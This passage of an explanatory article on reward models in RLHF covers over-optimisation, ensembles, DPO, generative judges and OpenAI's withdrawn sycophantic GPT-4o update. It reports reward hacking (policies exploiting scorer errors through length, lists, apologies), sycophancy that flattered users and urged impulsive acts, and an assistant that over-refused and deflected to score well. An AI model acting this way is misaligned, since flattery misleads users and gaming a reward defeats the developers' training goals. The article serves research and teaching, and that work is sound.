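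The correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the exact figures mean little. The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. More accurate reward models usually reached a given true score with less drift from the starting policy, and in longer runs the imperfect ones stopped helping sooner.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four published reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score gave scores with the highest variance for every policy, and training against it produced the largest gain in the scores it gave. But it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true score.

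These results help explain why Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predict best-of-n much better than they predict reinforcement learning. They also suggest collecting rankings of responses from the policy that the company is about to train. In the first experiment, more such data gave higher variance and better accuracy on the responses that the reward model would score.

Multiplying all the scores by a large number would increase the variance, but it didn't change the pattern in preliminary experiments. Each step estimates the right direction from a few samples, and larger scores also magnify the errors in that estimate. Training the reward model with a margin, as Meta did for Llama 2, is another possible remedy. *ReDit* (2025) instead adds random noise to rewards that can take only a few values, and reports faster training and better results.

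### Which mistakes matter?

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some mistakes in the scores make no difference to the policy and others help. Mistakes on responses that the policy rarely writes have almost no effect. A wrong score for a bad response usually doesn't matter either, as long as the score stays below the average, because training will still make that response less likely.

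Errors in the score can help when a mediocre response is common. In a simplified model, the push on a response is its probability times its advantage, which is its value minus the average. Suppose the policy writes a mediocre response worth 0.5 half the time, an excellent one worth 1 in 1 percent of cases, and worthless ones otherwise. The average is 0.26, so the push is 0.5 × 0.24, or 0.12, on the mediocre response and 0.01 × 0.74, or about 0.007, on the excellent one. The mediocre response becomes more likely much faster, and training can get stuck on it for a long time.

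If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of 0, the average falls to 0.01. The push on the mediocre response becomes slightly negative, and the excellent one gets the strongest push. The researchers' theory covers a single prompt and a simple kind of policy, but they also tested its implications on real language models. Accuracy measures that accounted for the harm of each mistake usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

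### Other uses in the laboratory

Developers can also use a reward model to help choose between models, without using it for training. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to decide how long to run supervised fine-tuning. The usual measure, how well the model predicts new examples written by labellers, got worse after one pass through the data. But the reward model's scores and people's ratings both kept improving with more training, so the researchers trained for 16 passes and chose the final model by its reward model score.

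They did the same for two rival models, which they had made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. For FLAN, the score levelled off after about 400,000 examples, which suggested that longer training would not help, and they picked the version with the highest score. Using high-scoring versions of both rivals made the comparison fairer. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. The team also used reward model scores to choose the prompt they wrote to help GPT-3 follow instructions.

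The reward model can provide the starting weights for PPO's value function, as it did for InstructGPT. The reward model scores a finished response, and the value function predicts that score from an unfinished one, so their tasks are similar. The larger reward models were unstable, which made them a worse starting point and was one reason for using a small one.

Finally, a reward model can select examples for more supervised fine-tuning. The policy generates several responses to each prompt and is then fine-tuned on the one the reward model scores highest. With the four wine responses, it would be trained only on the one with the warning. Meta used reward models this way for Llama 2 and Llama 3. The method uses best-of-n sampling to produce training data and is simpler than PPO, but it ignores how bad the rejected responses were.

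*DeepSeekMath* tested a version that kept only responses with correct answers to mathematics problems, so the filtering didn't need a reward model. Sampling from the policy as it improved worked much better than sampling from the original fine-tuned model. The difference was small at first and grew as the policy's responses became less like its initial ones.

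## What goes wrong when the score is pursued too hard?

When training pushes a policy towards a higher score, its responses improve for a while and then get worse, even though the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The learned score is the proxy reward, and the gold reward is what people really want, or a stronger model that stands in for it. Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

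### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt. A is mediocre and B is good. C is bad, but the reward model gives it the highest score.

| Response | Probability | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 39.9% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1% | 3 | −2 |

Labellers would probably never see C. Even if they ranked nine responses to this prompt, the chance that C was among them would be 0.9 percent. But training with a KL penalty of weight β moves the policy towards one that multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/β). The next table shows where training would end up with different penalties:

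| β | Probability of C | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 2.29 | −0.97 |

With a strong penalty, training mostly replaces A with B and quality improves, but with a weak penalty, C dominates. The average score rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the score would choose the worst policy.

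C's score is 5 points too high, and that error alone multiplies C's weight by 148 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result, in which the gap between training on the gold reward and training on the proxy grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

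Small random errors do less damage. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, then

$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and noise accounts for the rest. A higher score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise cannot explain why quality eventually falls. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers long after the extra length stops helping.

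### When the policy changes and the reward model does not

Labellers rank responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. Training then changes what the policy writes but not the reward model, so the reward model increasingly scores responses unlike any the labellers saw.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how little human rankings determine a reward model's scores on responses unlike those in its training data. For each task, they trained 25 reward models of the same size on the same data, changing only the random seeds. On ordinary test comparisons for summaries and chat responses, accuracy typically varied by less than one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs were each used to choose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. As reinforcement learning progressed,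 the models' rankings of the policy's responses also diverged.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar divergence at Anthropic. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two. The two reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The test probably understates the problem, because the two models may have shared errors that it could not detect.

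An earlier version of their assistant was also over-optimised, in a way users could see. It gave nearly the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. It could easily score well on harmful prompts by refusing or deflecting, and the data contained few examples of really good answers to them because the labellers had been choosing the more harmful of two responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a 2026 paper on adapting reward models during training, describes a similar case in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies.

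### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Tracking over-optimisation with human judgements is expensive because every stage of training needs many new labels. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They had this gold model score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check the results.

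They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold reward, α reflects how quickly optimisation increases it at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors limit it (this β is not the penalty weight). The best place to stop is where the slope of R is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

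With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n is 0.64 with four responses, peaks at 1.0 with about 150, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Choosing among 60,000 responses would then be hardly better than choosing among four, and would take 15,000 times as much computation.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 responses, and the curve still predicted the gold reward well when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right for very small changes, because its slope at the start is infinite.

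The experiments also varied the models, the data and the penalty:

- **Larger reward models did better.** For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size of proxy, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore let training continue for longer before quality declined.
- **More comparisons helped, after a minimum.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as many comparisons worked much better than going through the same ones four times.
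- **A larger policy was not more prone to over-optimisation.** Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one started out better and had less to gain.
- **The KL penalty worked like stopping early.** At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty.

The last result is surprising because the penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation. It did keep the policy from going too far, but ending training sooner could have done the same. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

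KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did to get the same improvement, so a distance that is safe with one method may not suit the other.

The gold model makes the curves easy to measure, but it is a reward model with the same basic design as the proxies, and its labels contain no random disagreement. The experiment measures the proxy's failure to copy the gold model but leaves out cases where human labellers choose a response that merely looks right.

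### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

$$\text{achievable gain in gold reward} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows. The number of responses in a ranking is usually also written K, but it is a different quantity.

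The formula comes from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Under these assumptions, two limits apply to any policy, however the developer trains it.

The first limit comes from the divergence budget, K. The reference policy chooses responses without knowing their rewards. A policy within a divergence of K from it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This limit is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

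The data set the second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average. Together, the two limits give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\big(K, \log(1 + 2pM)\big)}$$

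Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get close to this limit. With M comparisons, labellers can compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses and so rank the whole set. The policy then picks the best suitable response. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, this method falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about √2 when M and K are large. The same growth rate holds with noisy labels, but it may take more comparisons to appear.

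These results set an upper limit on what any method could gain from a given amount of data, but they do not predict how steeply quality falls when a developer optimizes the score too hard.

The experiment used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, in place of people. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

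The researchers tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For many values of n up to 8,192, they selected the response with the highest proxy score out of n, then recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any value of n. They also reweighted the same responses by e^(βr), where r is the proxy's score, to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

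The next table shows how well four possible curves fitted the best-of-n results, measured by R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. Each fit used ten reward models.

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

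The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M. For the smallest proxy, the two fit about equally well, and log M fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies without noise, √(log M) predicted the results significantly better, with an R² of 0.989 and 0.972 for best-of-n.

If the formula is right, each doubling of the data helps a little less than the one before. Going from 150,000 comparisons to 300,000 would help about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 1,200, and would take 250 times as many new labels.

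The formula also suggests that the budget K, which limits how hard the developer pursues the score, should grow in step with log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and with a larger one, training starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about 2.3. For best-of-n, where the divergence is roughly log n − 1, that means choosing among about ten times as many responses.

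Several features of the experiment limit what a company can learn from it. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. They also used the gold scores to find the best n, which a company without a gold reward model cannot do. They did not use human labels or train a policy, and they leave both for future work.

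### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

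OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial on their own, but together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

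OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each signal, but an example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering response scores −1 on the main signal and +1 on the thumbs signal, and an honest response scores 0 on both. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the flattering response gets −0.6 overall and training discourages flattery. If the main signal's share falls to 40 percent and the scores stay the same, the flattering response gets +0.2 and training encourages flattery.

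OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

The trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to press thumbs-up for flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and it then scores better on a test based on their ratings.

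OpenAI released the new version on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay one.

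The case resembles over-optimisation, because training raised a measure of approval and the product got worse. But it isn't a clean example of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, because the thumbs signal came from users rating single responses, not from labellers' rankings, and OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also hasn't said whether less training on the same signals would have avoided the problem.

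### Using several reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used groups of five, called ensembles. The five trained on the same data but with different random seeds. Suppose they give a response scores of 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 6.0, where the last is a mistake. There are three ways to combine them:

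| Method | Calculation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the five scores | 2.76 |
| Worst case | Lowest of the five scores | 1.8 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | Mean minus half the variance | 1.44 |

The mean still rewards the mistake. The worst case ignores it, and the uncertainty-weighted score penalises the response because the five models disagree.

Coste and colleagues tested these methods with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30 percent over a single reward model. When they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement, the improvement was up to about 75 percent. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

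Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They first had to make scores from different reward models comparable. Each model's scores for a prompt are shifted by its own unknown constant, so the lowest of five scores may come from the model with the lowest constant rather than the one that rates the response least favourably. They therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

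The members of a reward model ensemble can share one pretraining run and differ only in fine-tuning, or they can come from separate pretraining runs. One test compared the two kinds by having reward models choose the best of several summaries. A larger reward model then compared the choices with ordinary summaries from the fine-tuned policy. The choices of a single reward model won 85.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 90 percent for one with five separate runs. Separate pretraining produces more varied mistakes, but it requires repeating the most expensive stage of building a model.

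Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members shared an error. About 8 percent of the responses in the chat data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50 percent of the model's responses did. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original text. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

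Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain both results. They prove that if the members' errors are unbiased, the result of training against an ensemble approaches that of training on the gold reward as the ensemble grows. Adding members does not remove an error they all share. Reward models trained on the same rankings are bound to share some errors, because the labellers' biases are in the data. An ensemble therefore protects well against random errors from training, but poorly against a misleading pattern in the labels.

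### Collecting new comparisons

A developer can also have people compare the current policy's responses. Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week for about five weeks. They trained the best policy they could, had people compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. They often used several versions of the policy at once to keep the responses varied.

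This added 22,000 comparisons. People clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without them, but it had also benefited from more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore compared two datasets of the same size, using the same training settings for both. One contained about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original model. The other contained about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from a model that used best-of-n, and 15,000 from the weekly policies. People preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is stronger evidence than most of the results on ensembles, because people judged the final policies.

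The new comparisons were also harder. The final reward model predicted people's choices 74 percent of the time for responses from the original model, 70 percent for the best-of-n responses and 67 percent for those from the weekly policies. As responses improve, the differences between them become smaller and harder to learn.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the gold reward increases by

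$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one stage to two would help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances can be added together. Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) support the general pattern. Over-optimisation decreased with each new reward model, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting from the original policy in each round was most reliable, although it left less room for improvement.

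### Training on the reward model's own mistakes

New human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers search for a reward model's mistakes automatically. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes one such method, REFORM, which needs responses that are clearly good or bad but that the reward model scores incorrectly.

To find good responses with low scores, a program uses a policy trained on the human preferences. At each step it considers only this policy's most probable tokens and favours those that lower the reward model's score. To find bad responses with high scores, it uses a policy trained on the same preferences with winners and losers swapped, and favours tokens that raise the score. It keeps a response only if the scoring mistake reverses the order of a pair. For example, a new bad response must score higher than the original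 good one.

The researchers did this for the 5 percent of training pairs that the reward model already predicted best, because earlier work suggested that such pairs have a large influence on training. They added the mistakes to the data with the correct labels and retrained the reward model. For one dataset, this increased the number of pairs by 10 percent, from 42,537 to 46,790.

The new reward models generally performed better when the researchers padded responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but slightly worse when they put harmful words in capitals. On ordinary test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28 to 62.69 percent on one dataset and from 68.75 to 67.01 percent on the other. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, both drops could be due to chance. Another language model rated policies trained with the new reward models as good as before or slightly less harmful.

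REFORM takes little compute, but it uses the two policies to determine what counts as good and bad. If the human preferences contain a bias, the policy trained on them will have it too, and the search will not flag it as a mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang also say that no such search can find every failure. Their method could help choose which responses to show labellers next.

### Why a reward model goes stale

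A reward model can become less accurate within a single training run, as the policy's responses grow less like the ones that labellers ranked. The same can happen when a company reuses the reward model for a new policy, which may produce both mistakes and good answers that the old one never did. Malik and colleagues found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, which fits this explanation.

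Some researchers try to update the reward model during training without new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the reward model at every step, using groups of responses from the current policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes another, which gives the reward model access to the policy's internal vectors as they change during training. These methods can help the reward model adapt to new kinds of responses, but they provide no new evidence of what people think of those responses.

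How quickly a reward becomes unreliable during training also depends on what it measures. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Across 25,600 samples in a training run, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, although the policy's answers had changed and none of them had been used to calibrate the judge. The policy had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the questions had known answers. The standard for correctness also stays the same as the policy's answers change, whereas a reward model trained on rankings may have learned signs of quality, such as length or lists, that stop being useful once the policy produces them all the time.

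## Is a separate reward model trained on human rankings still needed?

For mathematics and programming, mostly not, because automatic checks can supply the reward. For open-ended requests, a developer still needs some way to judge which response is better, but the judgement doesn't have to come from a separate network or from people. Four alternatives replace different parts of the original recipe:

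| Method | Source of the reward | Does it need human comparisons? | Can the scorer also answer users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | The policy's own probabilities | Yes, unless an AI makes the comparisons | Yes, because it is the policy |
| Generative judge | A language model's written verdict | Not always | Yes, in principle |
| Verifiable reward | A program that checks the answer | No | No |
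| Written rubric | Grades on a list of criteria | Not always | The grader can |

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π\*. Rearranged, the formula gives a response's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under π\* and under the reference policy, plus β log Z. Nobody can calculate Z in practice, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels in the gap between two scores, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the gap is

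$$r(x, w) - r(x, l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)} + \underbrace{\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x)}_{0}$$

The earlier example with three responses shows the cancellation. The reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the scores were 0, 1 and 2, and with β at 1 the best policy had probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The logarithms of the ratios of policy to reference probability are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is lower than the original score by log Z, which is 1.03. The gaps between the scores are unchanged, so the probabilities contain everything that comparisons could have determined.

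DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π\* and uses the ordinary reward model loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the loss on every pair is 0.693. Training then makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones, with the largest updates coming from pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a simpler version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate.

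The log ratio of the policy's probability for a text to the reference policy's is called an implicit reward model. It is an exception to Karpathy's rule because the policy network that scores texts this way also generates answers, so a company can deploy it as an assistant.

DPO is much simpler than PPO because it needs two models during training instead of four, and the policy doesn't have to generate any responses. It also loses nothing in principle, since *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, under mild assumptions, a log ratio can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model, up to a constant for each prompt. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat existing methods on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

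Developers adopted DPO quickly once they found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. Meta also trained a separate reward model for Llama 3 and used it to select examples for fine-tuning, so DPO replaced only one of the reward model's uses there.

### Is the policy a good reward model?

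Usually it is a worse one than a separate network trained on the same comparisons. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models on UltraFeedback, a public set of chat comparisons. The table shows how often each kind preferred the right response:

| Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward model |
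|---|---|---|
| New comparisons from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same comparisons, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which rules out the popular explanation that the gap arises because it must learn both. Razin and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which a correct answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognised correct routes in 99.3 percent of new pairs, compared with 98.0 percent for the separate model, but it could not generate a single correct route. A reward model that can write may therefore still be useless as an assistant on problems it judges well.

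The researchers' explanation is that implicit reward models depend more on exact wording. A separate reward model calculates its score from the vector at the end of the response, which largely encodes meaning, so two responses that mean the same thing tend to get similar scores. An implicit reward model adds up the probabilities of particular tokens. Making one word more likely leaves less probability for other words that could fill the same place, so training that favours "I agree" can make "I share that view" less likely. In a small test, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement with a statement. Both got every original response right, but on paraphrases the separate models still got everything right while the implicit ones chose correctly only about 2 percent of the time.

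The result for mathematics and code goes the other way, and the researchers don't explain why. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that separate and implicit reward models performed about equally well on familiar data. On datasets from other sources, the separate model did better in more than 90 percent of the experiments, but by only 3 percentage points on average.

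A small loss of accuracy matters more when developers use the scorer to label new data. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses, a scorer ranks them, and DPO trains on the result. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of this with a 2-billion-parameter model and found that a separate reward model worked better as the scorer than DPO's implicit one. Ordinary DPO had raised the share of the model's responses that beat GPT-4's from 5.9 to 10.1 percent. The two iterative rounds raised it to 13.9 percent with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1 percent with the implicit one.

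### DPO also over-optimises

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate score to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisers of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the win rate rose and then fell, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described the results well. With weak penalties, the policy often performed best after a quarter of the data.

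Part of the reason may be that the loss contains only the difference between two log ratios, so it can improve while both responses become less likely. If the preferred response becomes half as probable and the rejected one a quarter as probable, the gap grows by 0.69β. The lost probability goes to other responses, which no labeller compared and DPO never samples during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality improves as preferred responses become somewhat less probable, but falls once the decline passes a certain point.

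DPO also has a problem when the data contain only one verdict on each pair of responses, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens. In an ordinary reward model this only stretches the scores, but in DPO it changes the policy itself, and the KL penalty may not limit the change. IPO, a related method, uses a fixed target for the gap instead, and it was less prone to over-optimisation. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two approaches have the same best policy only under a condition on the preferences. When the condition fails, some other policy has a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum.

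*Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports the same rise and fall. DPO's accuracy on unseen comparisons kept improving while its win rate against the reference policy peaked and then declined, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have trained for too long. A policy trained with GRPO against a separate reward model showed no such decline over the range tested, but DPO had the higher win rate at small distances from the reference policy. DPO is therefore a reasonable choice for a short round of training on existing comparisons that uses little compute, but a weaker one for moving a policy far from the reference.

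### Judges that write before they score

A generative judge is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more responses, writes an assessment and then gives a verdict. In the simplest version, a developer gives an existing model the kind of instructions a labeller would get, with no further training. In a well-known example that Lambert reproduces, the judge must compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, and end with a letter for the winner or a tie. Developers can also train a judge on human comparisons by making the letter that matches the human's choice more probable.

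The case for judges is that, unlike an ordinary reward model, they can work through a calculation before deciding whether an answer is right, spend more computation on a hard case and leave an explanation that people can check. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge and a scalar reward model (the ordinary kind, which outputs one number) from the same 3-billion-parameter language model on the same labelled comparisons. The judge was significantly better at picking the right response on two benchmarks.

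That advantage largely disappeared when they used the two models to train a policy. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, usually the probability that the judge prefers it to a reference response. Once the judge has written out its reasoning, this probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1. A response slightly better than the reference and one far better may both get 0.99, so the policy learns little from the difference.

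Wang and colleagues returned to rankings, using a judge that compares the policy's responses with one another. Each response's reward is its number of wins. If A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D, the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The judge compares each pair several times, and when its verdicts form a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, a program drops the ones with the least support. Using this method instead of probabilities raised the policy's score from 35.8 to 41.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0 to 11.2 percent on ArenaHard V2, two benchmarks of open-ended chat.

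Like the InstructGPT rankings, a count of wins doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. A variant that uses less compute compares each response with a few fixed reference responses, so similar responses can get similar rewards.

On public tests, judges and scalar reward models have different strengths. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, compiled results on RewardBench 2 for several scorers. The last column adds rubrics and code checks to the judge in the column before it:

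| Category | Skywork, scalar, 8 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-35B with rubrics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 90.5 | 92.2 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 77.7 | 82.7 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 88.6 | 97.3 |
| Average of all six categories | 84.1 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.1 |

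The judges do best in mathematics, where working through the problem helps. The small scalar model is much better than the judges at assessing safety and whether a response answers the question. Lambert concludes that generative judges tend to score lower than existing reward models on such tests. That is true of the plain judges here, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, so its score is weak evidence of what the strongest models can now do.

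A generative judge can also be a product. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is an assistant, and the same weights could answer one user's question and grade someone else's answer. Karpathy's objection to deploying a reward model therefore does not apply to this kind of judge.

A judge still has two drawbacks that a scalar reward model does not. It has to write text for every verdict, which makes it slow and expensive when a training run needs hundreds of thousands of verdicts. It can also change its verdict when the two responses swap places. Judges can be biased too. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, commercial language models favoured flattery far more often than people did.

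### Rewards from checking the answer

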